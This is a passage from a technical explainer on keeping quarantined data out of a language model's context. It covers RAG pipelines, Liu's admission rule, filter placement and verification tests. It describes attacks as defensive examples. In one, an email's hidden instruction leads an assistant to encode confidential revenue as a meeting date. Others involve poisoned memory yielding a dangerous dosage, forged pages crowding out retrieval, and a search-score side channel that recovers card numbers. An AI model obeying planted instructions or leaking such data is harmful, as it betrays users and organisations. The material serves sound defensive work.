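# Detecting leakage of quarantined data into a language model's context

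## What quarantined data is, and how a model's context is put together

Quarantined data is data that a computer system still holds but that a rule keeps from a language model for some or all requests. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text it receives. An organisation may quarantine a document because it is confidential, because the person asking is not allowed to see it, because someone has withdrawn or deleted it, or because an attacker may have tampered with it. Leakage means that the data reaches the model anyway. This need not involve the model's training, because most applications built on language models gather material for each request from search indexes, old conversations, files and other programs, and that material can include quarantined data.

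A model's context is everything it reads in a single call. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of the context. Context assembly is the step in which software selects and joins these pieces. A model call is one physical request to a model, so a retry after a network error is a new call, and so is a switch to a backup model. Software may assemble the context afresh before each call, so an item left out of one call can still enter the next. The exclusion rule, which determines whether an item may enter the context of a given call, must therefore hold for every call.

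Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write assembly as a function:

C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

The context C is made from pieces c₁ to cₙ, which are the instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory of earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the surroundings, and the user's question. The function A formats each piece and joins the results. Mei and colleagues treat the design of the whole pipeline as an optimisation problem: choose the functions that maximise the expected quality of the model's output within hard constraints, of which they single out the length limit, |C| ≤ L_max. Retrieval should ideally pick the knowledge that has the highest mutual information with the correct answer, given the question, which is the text that removes the most uncertainty about the answer. Neither expression includes permission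 to use the text. If a quarantined memo contains the exact answer, it is the best possible choice by this criterion, and a better search engine will find it more reliably. The pipeline therefore needs a separate constraint to exclude quarantined data.

### One request to a workplace assistant

Suppose an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, which delivery date the company agreed with a supplier. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot receives the prompt, looks up related company data and adds it to the prompt, a process Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to a language model, post-processes the reply and returns it to the app. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and whatever the user attaches as possible sources.

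An assistant of this kind starts from instructions in which its developers describe how the model should behave and which tools it can request. The software then adds the earlier turns of the conversation. The model doesn't remember those turns, so the application sends them again, including any quotation in yesterday's answer from a document that the company withdrew this morning. When a conversation outgrows the length limit, many applications use compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the work continues from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the new context holds the summary plus the five files that the assistant opened most recently, according to Anthropic. Such a summary is a derived item, meaning something made from other data, and it can preserve the content of a source that has since been quarantined.

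Next, the system searches company documents for text related to the employee's question. Having a model answer with the help of retrieved text is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, describes how the documents are usually prepared. Software cuts them into passages, or chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers called the chunk's embedding. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so vector search converts the question in the same way and finds the chunks whose vectors are nearest to it. Top-k retrieval keeps the k nearest chunks, perhaps five or twenty.

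Copilot's index combines this matching by meaning with ordinary word matching. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". This makes it harder to keep a subject away from the model by blocking a few keywords.

The nearest chunks are not always the most useful, so a system may add reranking, in which another model reorders the candidates by how well each fits the question. It may also replace long documents with summaries to save space. Elastic, a search vendor, recommends both for suitable cases in its guide *How to defend your RAG system from context poisoning*. Permission checks also belong at about this stage. Microsoft states that Copilot's grounding reaches only content that the current user is already authorized to open. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent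 Memory*, argues for checking permissions before ranking, since a forbidden item filtered out afterwards has already taken a place that a permitted item could have filled. Liu's design checks again at each model call because permissions can change in between.

Long-term memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions, is easy to overlook. Copilot has a setting that lets it refer to the user's work data. Microsoft notes that Copilot still uses the user's profile and personalisation preferences when this setting is off, so turning it off does not give the user a blank slate.

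The model's output can also bring more material into its context. In the design described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), the model outputs a line of text in an agreed format, such as a request to search the user's email for certain words. Ordinary code detects the line, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. Some assistants open files this way without using an index. Anthropic cites this as an advantage of Claude Code, because its file-search commands avoid the problem of stale indexes. It also makes quarantine harder, because deleting a document from the index doesn't stop the assistant from opening the file. An assistant can also give part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own context, which reads widely and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

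The software then formats the pieces, joins them and calls the model, usually more than once. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a typical request into eight stages. The model runs at least twice, first to plan which tools to use and again after the software has run the tools and assembled a final prompt. The middle stages can repeat. In the supplier example, the first context might hold a few harmless emails and the second the full text of a contract that the model asked to open, so an inspector who checked only the first would miss the contract.

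Data keeps moving after the model replies. Copilot looks up more company data during post-processing. Bodea and colleagues warn that answers stored in logs, conversation histories or caches can turn up in later searches, so a stored answer that contains quarantined data becomes a new source of it.

### Reasons for quarantine, and what counts as harm

Confidentiality is the most familiar reason. Microsoft describes a fictional company, Contoso, that puts sensitivity labels on its files and sets a policy to keep Copilot from processing anything labeled "Highly Confidential" or "Personal". (A label is metadata on an item that says who may see it, how far to trust it or whether it is in quarantine.) The policy applies even when the employee using Copilot could open the file herself. Contoso wants to keep private information out of summaries, so the concern is where the text goes next more than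 what the employee learns. The policy does not cover calendar invitations or emails from before 2025, and the software does not scan files that users upload with a prompt. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The protection also used to cover only files in Microsoft's own cloud storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announces an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, starting in mid-April 2026.

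In other cases, whether data causes harm depends on who is present. Liu considers a personal assistant that acts for its owner in several conversations. Alice tells it one fact in a private chat, and another fact comes up in a group chat with Alice and Bob. When Bob later talks to the assistant alone, the fact from the group chat may enter the context, but the one from Alice's private chat may not. Withholding too much is also a fault, since Bob is entitled to what he heard in the group. Liu's design fails closed, meaning that it excludes an item when the information needed to decide is missing or contradictory. If the software cannot establish who is present, only public items enter the context.

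Perhaps nobody would mind if a user saw withdrawn material, but it can make the model's answer wrong or muddled. Elastic gives the example of a search for instructions on setting up a login system, in an index that still holds old manuals. The current page gets a relevance score of 24.5, a page from 2023 gets 23.8 and a deprecated one gets 22.9, so all three reach the model, which has to choose between contradictory methods. A filter for published pages from the last six months removes the old ones. The scores are a vendor's illustration, but the problem is general, because a relevance score measures how well a page matches the question, and an obsolete page can match it about as well as a current one. If a person asked for the data to be deleted, the harm in using it is a broken commitment, even if the answer is correct and no outsider sees it.

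When data is quarantined for suspected poisoning, the harm comes from what the model does with it rather than from what the model reveals. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker gets a false medical record into the long-term memory of an AI medical assistant. A clinician later asks for a dosage, and the model reasons in valid steps from the false record to a dangerous recommendation. A program that scans answers for confidential phrases would miss this, because the answer reveals no secret.

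Whatever the reason for a quarantine, it has to cover material derived from the original file as well as the file itself. Under Liu's rule, an item stays out of the context if any of its direct or indirect sources is superseded, frozen, revoked or quarantined.

### Exposure and disclosure

Exposure means that quarantined data was in the model's context, whether or not the output revealed it, which would be disclosure. Many safeguards address only disclosure, such as blacking out names or account numbers before the user sees the answer. As Liu points out, the model has already processed the data by then, and redaction cannot undo that. The data may have shaped the rest of the model's advice, or been copied into a search request or a memory note.

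A good answer does not show that the context was clean. Liu generated 10,000 artificial histories of conversations among several people and compared retrieval with and without a check on who was present. Without the check, 82% of contexts contained a forbidden item, but only seven answers substituted a fact about the wrong person, too few for Liu's planned statistical test. With the check, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item. The 82% is not an estimate of how often real assistants leak, because Liu deliberately included tempting facts about other people in the histories. An answer can also reveal a forbidden fact without confusing two people, so counting substitutions can miss disclosures. Still, an evaluator who checked the answers only for substitutions would have seen almost no sign that most of the unchecked contexts contained forbidden items.

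A secret in the answer also does not prove that the secret was in the context, because a model can repeat sensitive text that it absorbed in training. Bodea and colleagues found that few of the works they reviewed specify which form of leakage they protect against. A claim that a product "prevents leakage" is hard to assess without knowing at which point the product prevents it.

In its preview-period description of its label policy, Microsoft stated that the content of an excluded item "won't be used in the response", which is compatible with exposure. Microsoft later added that the content is not "accessed by Copilot", which rules out exposure if it is accurate. That claim still needs to be tested, and the new wording is not evidence that the software changed. According to both descriptions, the item can still appear among the citations, so a user may learn that the file exists.

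### The "quarantined model" in security writing

The security literature also uses "quarantined" to describe a kind of model. In 2023, Willison proposed pairing a privileged model, which takes instructions from the user and has tools, with a quarantined model, which has no tools and is meant to read untrusted text such as incoming email. Ordinary software passes material between the two, and the privileged model sees only placeholder names in place of the text. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that builds on the proposal, keeps the term, and the passage Willison quotes from it describes the quarantined model as unable to call tools. Quarantined data is data that must stay out of a model's context, so in Willison's scheme the email would be quarantined data only for the privileged model.

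### The order of the checks

Someone who has to verify that quarantined data stays out can work through the checks in this order:

1. Write down the exclusion rule: which items, for which calls and users, and what happens when information is missing.
2. Trace every path into the context, including search, memory, tools and direct file reads.
3. Find the copies and derived items, using lineage, the record of which sources each derived item came from.
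4. Confirm that labels survive when a model rewrites or summarises the text.
5. Record what the software sent in each model call, and search those records.
6. Plant markers (unique strings) in quarantined data and test whether they turn up in the context, before release and after each change.
7. Where nobody can read the context, test from outside through the system's answers.
8. Before accepting a clean result, ask whether the test would have caught a leak.

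## Writing an exclusion rule that can be checked

Nobody can test the rule "The assistant must not use confidential files" as written, because "use" could mean finding a file in a search, reading it, quoting it or letting it shape an answer. A tester who looks only at answers often can't tell which of these happened. *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), gives an example. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. In text that Alice can't see, he also tells her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds a revenue of $7 million and offers 7 May. Alice approves the draft because the date looks ordinary. A scan of the draft for confidential material would find none, but an inspector could have found the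 revenue figure in the context.

A testable rule is therefore a condition on the context:

> For every model call, including retries and switches to a backup model, the context contains no item that fails the admission condition at the time of the call.

Ordinary code should be able to evaluate the admission condition from stored facts, such as an item's label and the names of the people present. "Confidential" qualifies only once someone has decided which labels count. Asking a model to judge each case is a weaker basis. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, covers ARBITER, a filter that uses AI to infer what a user's role may see. Over 389 queries ARBITER reached an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.)

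### Liu's admission rule

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, starts from a single test, V(C) ⊆ Aud(F). A stored fact F may enter the context only if everyone now viewing the conversation C belongs to the audience that was present when the software recorded F. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, from September 2026, Liu adds time, later permissions and the state of an item's sources:

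Adm(C, t) = { m : Current(m, t) ∧ ∃A ∈ AuthSets(m, t) : V(C) ⊆ A }

- Adm(C, t) is the set of items that may enter the context for conversation turn C at time t.
- m is a stored item, such as a fact or a summary.
- Current(m, t) holds when the record of m's sources is complete and neither m nor any of its direct or indirect sources is superseded, frozen, revoked or quarantined.
- V(C) is the set of viewers, meaning the people or AI agents taking part in that turn. It always includes the assistant's owner.
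- AuthSets(m, t) is the collection of audiences authorised to see m. One is the original audience, Aud(m). Any others come from grants, which are later decisions to let one exact set of people see this one item.
- The remaining signs are ∧ for "and", ∃ for "there is at least one" and ⊆ for "is contained in".

An item may enter the context if it and all its sources are current and at least one of its authorised audiences includes every viewer.

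The condition covers quarantine for everyone and quarantine for some people. An item that isn't current stays out of every call, even when the owner is alone with the assistant. An item that fails only the audience test stays out when the wrong person is present. A policy like Contoso's, which applies even to employees who can open the files, has to go into the currency test, because an audience test would let those employees' requests through.

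The assistant may use a fact only when a single permitted audience contains all the viewers. Suppose a fact has the original audience {owner, Alice} and the owner later grants access to {owner, Bob}. The assistant may use the fact with Alice or with Bob, but not when both are present, since neither set contains them both. A programmer might mistakenly merge the sets into {owner, Alice, Bob}, and Liu lists this among the defects to plant in the software when testing it. Liu accepts the overblocking that results when Alice and Bob both know the fact, because software that worked out from the content who already knows what could make mistakes that leak.

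Adding a viewer can remove items from the admissible set but never add any. This gives an inspector a quick check, because if an item appears in the context only after another person joins, and nothing else has changed, the software is wrong.

The rule restricts who may see an item, but not what it may be used for. Alice might mention an illness while arranging sick leave, and the same fact would be admissible when she later asks for help with a job application. An organisation that objects to this has to add its own condition. The rule also doesn't require that the task need the item. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an assistant should weigh this need when it plans, because one plan may do the job with less disclosure than another, even if the other plan needs every one of its permissions.

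### Alice, Bob and a quarantined price list

Suppose the assistant has stored four items:

- f₁, a launch date from a group chat, with the audience {owner, Alice, Bob}.
- f₂, Alice's private remark that she may resign, with the audience {owner, Alice}.
- f₃, a price list that anyone may see.
- s, a summary that a model wrote from f₁ and f₃. Its audience is {owner, Alice, Bob}, the people who may see both sources.

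When Bob talks to the assistant, the viewers are {owner, Bob}. f₁ may enter the context because its audience includes both of them, but f₂ may not because its audience doesn't include Bob. Someone then discovers that the price list may be a forgery and quarantines f₃.

| Who is present | Admissible before | Admissible after |
|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | f₁, f₂, f₃, s | f₁, f₂ |
| Owner and Alice | f₁, f₂, f₃, s | f₁, f₂ |
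| Owner and Bob | f₁, f₃, s | f₁ |
| Owner, Alice and Bob | f₁, f₃, s | f₁ |
| Not established | f₃ | nothing |

The rule excludes the summary along with the price list, although the launch date in it is sound. The software doesn't check which sentence came from which source, so it has to withhold the whole summary. The launch date is still available through f₁, and the software could write a new summary from that. If the lineage of s were visibly incomplete, s would have been inadmissible from the start. A lineage record that looks complete but omits f₃ is more dangerous, because the summary would then pass the test and bring the forged prices into the context.

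### Failing closed

Liu's fallback to public items follows from the same formula. When the viewers are unknown, V(C) becomes everyone, and only public items have an audience that includes everyone. Likewise, if the software can't determine who heard a fact, it does not record the fact or guess an audience. In the earlier paper, Liu also found summaries of people and organisations that could mix facts from several audiences, with no record of which fact came from where. The assistant withholds those summaries from everyone except the owner.

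Failing closed loses information that people are entitled to. Liu measured this loss in a small study with seven kinds of faulty identity evidence, such as missing, stale or conflicting records of who took part. He compared four policies for the period before anyone had resolved the identities.

| Policy | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
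| Fall back to public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Quarantine until someone settles the identities | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Let only the owner see the items until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

In these cases, the policies all failed closed, but their losses ranged from about a quarter of the permitted items to nearly two thirds. An exclusion rule should therefore name the fallback it requires. Because the cases were constructed, the range doesn't predict how much an ordinary user would lose.

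The rule should also specify what the user is told when something is missing. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with assistants that query company databases, lists three options for a request that is only partly permitted: refuse it, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow it. An explanation is helpful if the missing item is an expired manual, but it reveals sensitive information if the item is a plan to buy a competitor. In Liu's earlier design, a direct lookup returns the same "not found" reply whether an entry is forbidden or doesn't exist. If a user types an ambiguous client name and the assistant offers a list of possible matches, the permission check has to come before the list.

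### One snapshot for each call

Permissions can change while the software is assembling a context. Suppose it checks half the items, an administrator then revokes access to one file and releases another, and the software checks the rest. The finished context may comply with neither the old policy nor the new one, and an inspector would have no fixed standard to judge it by.

Liu's solution is to give each model call one snapshot, a frozen record of the audiences, grants and quarantine states at time t. The software checks every item against the snapshot and seals the context before calling the model. Anyone who has the snapshot and the context can recompute Adm(C, t) and compare. A retry gets a new snapshot, so an item that was admissible at the first attempt may be missing from the second.

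The snapshot has to be recent when the call goes out. If the call waits in a queue for computing capacity after the software takes the snapshot, someone may revoke a file in the meantime. Liu tests one implementation by deliberately putting the snapshot at the wrong point relative to such waits and to retries. A snapshot can also be consistent but out of date if policy changes travel slowly, as they can at Microsoft. A rule for Copilot would therefore have to state whether t refers to when an administrator changes a policy or when the change arrives. In either case, a revocation takes effect at the next call, because it can't withdraw text from a context that the software has already sealed.

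### What the rule takes on trust

Liu proves that a correct implementation admits nothing outside Adm(C, t), and that an exhaustive search returns everything inside it that matches the query's other filters. The proof doesn't require the model, the search ranking or the stored text to be trustworthy, but it does require correct identities and labels and a check on every path into the context.

Messaging services identify people by email addresses, account names or phone numbers, and software has to map each of these to one person. If it maps Bob's address to Alice, a correctly working rule will still admit Alice's secrets to Bob's conversation. Liu's guarantee doesn't cover forged identities either.

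Labels here include audiences, grants, quarantine states and lineage. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and that organisations need ways to find and fix the errors. If someone shares a salary file with the whole company by mistake, every employee passes the access check for that file.

The third assumption is easy to break, because one assistant can have several stores that each feed the context. In the earlier paper, Liu audited a buffer of recent messages, a store of summaries and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and each applied the check at a different point. Liu also cites a shared-memory service whose developers reported that fetching a record by its identifier bypassed a restriction. If a path like that exists, the proof no longer applies to the system, even if the checks on all other paths work.

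### Who counts as a viewer

The organisation decides who belongs in V(C). Including only the person using the assistant, as Copilot's permission check does, wouldn't have stopped the attack with the meeting date, because Alice is allowed to see Project X's revenue.

Bhatt and colleagues require that all users involved in an interaction have access to an item before the model receives it. For a reply to Bob, that means Alice and Bob. If Bob's email also went to Charlie, Charlie needs access too, and in a shared document, everyone who can read the document needs access to the item. In Liu's notation, V(C) becomes {Alice, Bob}, and because the revenue file's audience doesn't include Bob, the file stays out of the context. The model then has no revenue data to encode, even if nobody detects the hidden instruction. This is an advantage over filters that try to recognise malicious text, which sometimes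 fail.

Bhatt and colleagues make an exception when Alice reviews drafts before they go out. The assistant may then ask for her explicit consent to include an item that Bob can't see. If the assistant sends replies by itself, it has to leave the item out. The consent has to concern the item rather than the finished draft, because Alice can't learn anything from "7 May" in the draft but might well object if asked whether to use Project X's revenue in a reply to Bob. Liu's grants are similar. Each covers one item and one exact audience and requires an authenticated decision.

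The requirement could make an assistant much less useful for outside correspondence. If Bob works for another company, he probably has access to little besides the emails he and Alice have exchanged, so the assistant could use little else without asking her. Bhatt and colleagues argue for the principle but don't measure this loss. The requirement also can't cover people who see the text later. Alice may forward the reply, or someone may gain access to the shared document next week. A checkable rule has to define the viewers as of the time of the call, for example as everyone on the recipient list and everyone who can open the document at that moment.

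Quarantined data can also come from the model, if the company has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on internal documents. Bhatt and colleagues would allow such a model only if every participant may see every document used to fine-tune it, and would otherwise use a public model. The exclusion rule should therefore also list the permitted models, especially where the software can switch to a backup model. Microsoft has built an initial version of the fine-tuning rule into its Copilot Tuning product.

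### Three strengths of guarantee

A quarantined item can affect an answer without ever entering the context, so a claim that a system "excludes" it can mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The item is absent from the context.
2. It also takes no candidate slot, meaning that it never occupies a place in the search results that a permitted item could have had.
3. It also has no effect on ranking, so the permitted items come out in the same order as if the quarantined item did not exist.

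If a search fetches the 20 best matches and 18 of them are quarantined, removing those 18 afterwards leaves the model with only two documents. In Liu's main experiment, filtering afterwards lost nothing because there were only eight competing items, too few to fill 20 places. Filtering afterwards also fails to keep a quarantined item out if a language model reranks the results first, because that model has already read the item in a separate call.

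Liu's reference designs check permissions before ranking, which protects the slots. They do not promise that quarantined items have no effect on ranking, because word-based search uses statistics about the whole collection. A common ranking formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*, the documentation of a search library, gives the weight of a word as:

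weight = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents where 50 mention "Falcon", the word's weight is ln(950.5 / 50.5 + 1), or 2.99. If 40 of those 50 are quarantined and the software leaves them out of the count, N falls to 960 and n to 10, and the weight becomes ln(950.5 / 10.5 + 1), or 4.52. The numerator doesn't change because the 950 documents without the word are still counted.

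This can change which permitted documents the model reads. Suppose the query is "Falcon delivery", and 30 documents, none of them quarantined, contain "delivery". That word has a weight of 3.49 in the full collection and 3.45 without the quarantined documents. Suppose also that two permitted documents are alike except that one contains only "Falcon" and the other only "delivery". If the quarantined documents are counted, the "delivery" document scores higher, by 3.49 to 2.99. If they are not, the "Falcon" document scores higher, by 4.52 to 3.45. When there is room for only one document, counting the quarantined documents therefore changes which one the model reads.

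*Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, 2017) showed that outsiders can exploit this effect. On a test installation of the search engine Elasticsearch, one account stored a document with a unique word and recorded its search score. When a second account stored the same word, the first account's score fell, even though a filter hid the second account's document from it. An attacker can therefore plant a document containing a guessed word and a random string, search for each, and conclude that someone else has the guessed word if it scores lower than the random string. Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the first digits and the last four of a credit card number in a private GitHub file could recover the rest in under a day, using 191 free accounts. Hiding the scores didn't prevent this on GitHub, because the order of the results showed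 which term scored lower. GitHub may have changed its search since then. The attack would be harder through an assistant that shows only a written answer, though the choice and order of its citations might reveal something.

### What each strength costs, and when absence is enough

Keeping an item absent is the easiest promise to meet, since the software can check the assembled pieces just before the call, though it may have to search again if the filter removes too much. Protecting the slots requires building the permission check into the search itself. This can be awkward for vector search, which often uses approximate indexes to avoid comparing the question with every stored vector. Liu cites work showing that filters undermine the assumptions these indexes rely on for accuracy. Liu's two reference designs use word search instead, and one of them checks every stored item before ranking.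 A search took a median of about 0.6 to 0.8 seconds in a store of 134 items on a laptop. Liu gives no time for the same search without the checks, so the figures don't show how much the protection slows the search.

When the quarantine applies to everyone, removing the documents' effect on ranking is fairly simple, because they can be taken out of the index. The effect may not disappear immediately. Wang and colleagues observed services in which word counts fell only after a background process had purged the deleted files. When the quarantine depends on who is asking, each audience needs its own index or its own statistics. Separate indexes can be too expensive for a large service, and a user with few documents gets poor estimates of which words are rare.

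Wang and colleagues propose taking the word counts from public text instead. They tested this on about 530,000 documents, replacing the real counts with counts from the Enron emails, a large public collection. Across 150 queries, the share of relevant documents among the top five results fell from 0.44 to 0.43 with BM25, and searches took about 1% longer. Both changes are small, but the test covered only one collection of English prose, and the searches weren't very accurate even with the real counts.

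For an obsolete manual, keeping it out of the context is usually enough, since it matters little if it slightly changes how the current manuals are ranked. Suspected poisoning also calls for protected slots, because an attacker may have written dozens of documents to match one question, and filtering them out after retrieval could leave the model with nothing to read. The effect on ranking matters when the presence of a word is secret, such as the code name of a merger, and people outside the permitted group can add documents and watch the results. It also matters if an organisation has promised someone that deleted data will have no further influence, because a word count that still includes the deleted file breaks that promise.

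## Checking search, retrieval and direct file reads

Software can remove quarantined items at four points between the store and the context. The organisation can build a separate index without them, the database can hide their rows, the search engine can check their metadata while it searches, or the application can drop them after ranking. The choice determines whether the system can also keep quarantined items from taking up candidate slots or affecting the ranking. The table assumes that labels are correct and that the filter runs on every search.

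| Position of the filter | Absent from the context? | Takes no candidate slot? | No effect on ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the index keeps its own word counts |
| Row security in the database | Yes | Only if the database applies it before choosing candidates | Not if word counts include hidden rows |
| Metadata filter during search | Yes | Only if the engine applies it before choosing candidates | Not if word counts include hidden items |
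| Filter after ranking | Yes, except where a model reranks first | No | No |

### Separate indexes

A company might keep one index for its legal department and another for everyone else. A search of the general index can't return the legal department's files because that index doesn't contain them.

Separate indexes are the easiest arrangement to audit. An inspector can export the identifier of every chunk in an index and compare the list with the permitted files, without guessing which questions would reveal a leak. The comparison should cover chunks as well as files, because an incomplete removal can leave a few passages behind. The inspector also has to confirm that the software searches the right index by sending the same question from accounts in different departments and recording which index each search used.

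The number of indexes can grow quickly, since under Liu's rule an owner with ten contacts has 1,024 possible sets of viewers. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) lists cost among the pressures that lead companies to put several tenants (customers or departments with their own data) on shared infrastructure.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) examines a way to share one index across access policies without checking labels during the search. The software transforms the embeddings differently for each policy, for example by rotating them, so that a question matches well only with documents under the same policy. A search that always returns the k nearest vectors may still return a forbidden document when there are few good matches. A system that relies on this method alone needs to be tested with questions that no permitted document answers.

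### Row security in the database

With row-level security, an administrator attaches a filter condition to a database table. The database applies it to every query from an ordinary account, even if the application's programmers forget to include it in their code.

*Protection Is Not One Event* credits this method with reducing leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero, citing *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026). Budigi and Sirigiri stored 50,000 documents from 20 tenants in a PostgreSQL database and compared two designs. The first ran a vector search, looked up the metadata in a separate table and merged the results in application code. They simulated leakage in this design to model the filter bugs of real applications, and two of its 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked. The second put the vector search and the tenant condition into a single database query, and none of its 1,000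 queries leaked.

Two leaks against none is a small difference. If the true leak rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 queries would still show no leaks about one time in twenty. The 0.2% also depends on the bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate, so it doesn't estimate how often real applications leak.

A more serious problem is that the query Budigi and Sirigiri print doesn't use row-level security. The application has to supply the tenant condition in the query's WHERE clause, which specifies the rows to return. They write that nobody can forget the filter in this design, but a programmer who adds a second query without the clause would get every tenant's rows. Their experiment supports searching and filtering in one step, but it provides little evidence of how well a database protects data when the application's query is wrong.

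To test that protection, an inspector can log in as a user who has no access to any rows and run a query with no tenant condition. The query should return nothing. The test has to use the same database account as the assistant, because PostgreSQL superusers and, by default, table owners bypass row policies. If the application reuses one connection for many users, the inspector should also alternate between two users on it to check whether the first user's identity carries over to the second.

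Even a correct row policy can reveal something about hidden rows. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) reports that earlier researchers showed that the time a query takes can reveal whether a hidden row contains a value the attacker guessed. The row itself stays out of the context, so this leak would not violate a rule that only requires hidden rows to be absent from it.

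### Metadata filters during search

Most search engines can store labels with each chunk and apply a filter to a query, such as "status is current and the audience includes Bob". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends enforcing access before the vector search where possible, so that the embeddings of forbidden documents don't influence the user's results. It also recommends keeping the record of a text's origin when the text is split into chunks. Otherwise a chunk can lose its file's quarantine label, and a filter that excludes only chunks labelled "quarantined" will let it through. A filter that requires the label "current" would exclude the unlabelled chunk.

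A database may apply a query's conditions only after the search has chosen its candidates. Many vector indexes use HNSW, a method that links each vector to its neighbours and follows the links towards the question. In the version of PostgreSQL's vector extension that Budigi and Sirigiri used, an HNSW search collects 40 rows by default, and the database then applies the other conditions to those rows. If 20 tenants had equal shares of the data, an average of two of the 40 rows would belong to the right tenant, although the query asks for five. The database can choose another plan that avoids this, and Budigi and Sirigiri don't report how many results their queries returned. A tester can check for missing results by running the query for a small tenant and counting the rows it returns.

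The filter also fails if the application leaves it out. One precaution is to route every search through a single function that won't run without a filter condition. The inspector then has to look for code that calls the search engine directly.

### Filtering after ranking

*RAG Authorization*, part of the documentation for the open-source permission service OpenFGA, describes the simplest arrangement. The search returns candidates, the service checks whether the user may view each one, and the application passes the permitted ones to the model. Alternatively, the application can request a list of everything the user may read and discard any candidate that isn't on it. Filtering after the search works with any search engine, and the check can use current permissions instead of a copy stored in the index. OpenFGA recommends checking after retrieval in all cases, contrary to the advice to enforce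 access before the search. Checking before or after the search can keep an item out of the answering model's context, but filtering afterwards can leave that model with too little to read.

Suppose an employee asks how to change a supplier's bank details, and the company has just quarantined 18 pages that an attacker wrote to match that question. The application needs five passages and fetches the top 20 as candidates. The filter removes the 18 forged pages and leaves two passages, which ranked 7th and 19th. The application didn't fetch three more permitted passages, which ranked 23rd, 31st and 40th. If the one ranked 23rd contains the rule that a second person must approve the change, the model will answer without it.

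Filtering before ranking would have delivered all five passages. Fetching more candidates also helps. If a share *a* of the matching passages is permitted, K candidates include K × *a* permitted passages on average. Here *a* is 2/20, or 0.1, so the application would need 50 candidates to average five permitted passages. But if each candidate independently had a 10% chance of being permitted, 50 candidates would include at least five permitted ones only 57% of the time, and reaching 95% would take 89 candidates. Quarantined pages on the same subject tend to rank close together, so any fixed number can be too small. It is safer to keep fetching until the application has five permitted passages or no matches remain.

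Programmers sometimes have the system run a broader second search when the first returns few results. If the second search lacks the quarantine filter, it will bring in quarantined items precisely when many of them match the query, because filtering them out leaves the first search with few results.

To detect starvation, an inspector can log how many passages the application requested, fetched, removed and delivered. A stronger test is to run the same questions on the full collection and on a copy without the quarantined items, then compare what would enter the context. Quarantined items took up slots if the full collection's results lack passages that the copy's results include, and they affected the ranking if the passages appear in a different order.

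### Why one study reports 86.1% and another zero

Published results on filtering after retrieval seem to conflict. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that it "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries", citing a 2026 paper by Namboothiri. But when Liu tested a filter that runs after ranking, no forbidden item reached the final context.

The two studies probably count exposure at different points. Liu inspects the exact context of each model call after the filter has run, so measured exposure is zero if the filter drops every forbidden item. A working filter could not leave forbidden passages in 86.1% of final contexts, so unless Namboothiri's filter was faulty, that figure must refer to an earlier stage, most likely the list of candidates that the search fetched. Namboothiri proposes a principle called Authorization-First Retrieval, under which the permission check determines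 which items the search may consider. By that standard, fetching a forbidden candidate is a failure even if the application later discards it. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the percentage without specifying where Namboothiri counted, so this explanation is an inference.

Even if each candidate has a small chance of being forbidden, a large share of searches can include at least one forbidden candidate. If each of 20 candidates independently had a 9.4% chance of being forbidden, that share would be 1 − (1 − 0.094)²⁰, or 86%. With five candidates, it would be 39%. The share depends heavily on how many candidates the software fetches and how much of the collection the user may not see. It doesn't predict how often quarantined data will reach the answering model in another system.

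If a language model reranks the 20 candidates before the filter runs, that call counts as exposure by Liu's measure, and an inspector who records only the final call would miss it. Reranking before filtering also breaks Namboothiri's principle, which Liu summarises as requiring authorization before any learned component. Liu's experiment ranked items with a fixed word-matching program, so its result of zero doesn't extend to a system that reranks with a model before filtering.

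An embedding model, which may run on another company's servers, also reads each passage when the software builds the index. An exclusion rule should therefore state whether it covers embedding models and rerankers as well as the model that writes the answer.

### Wrong labels and learned filters

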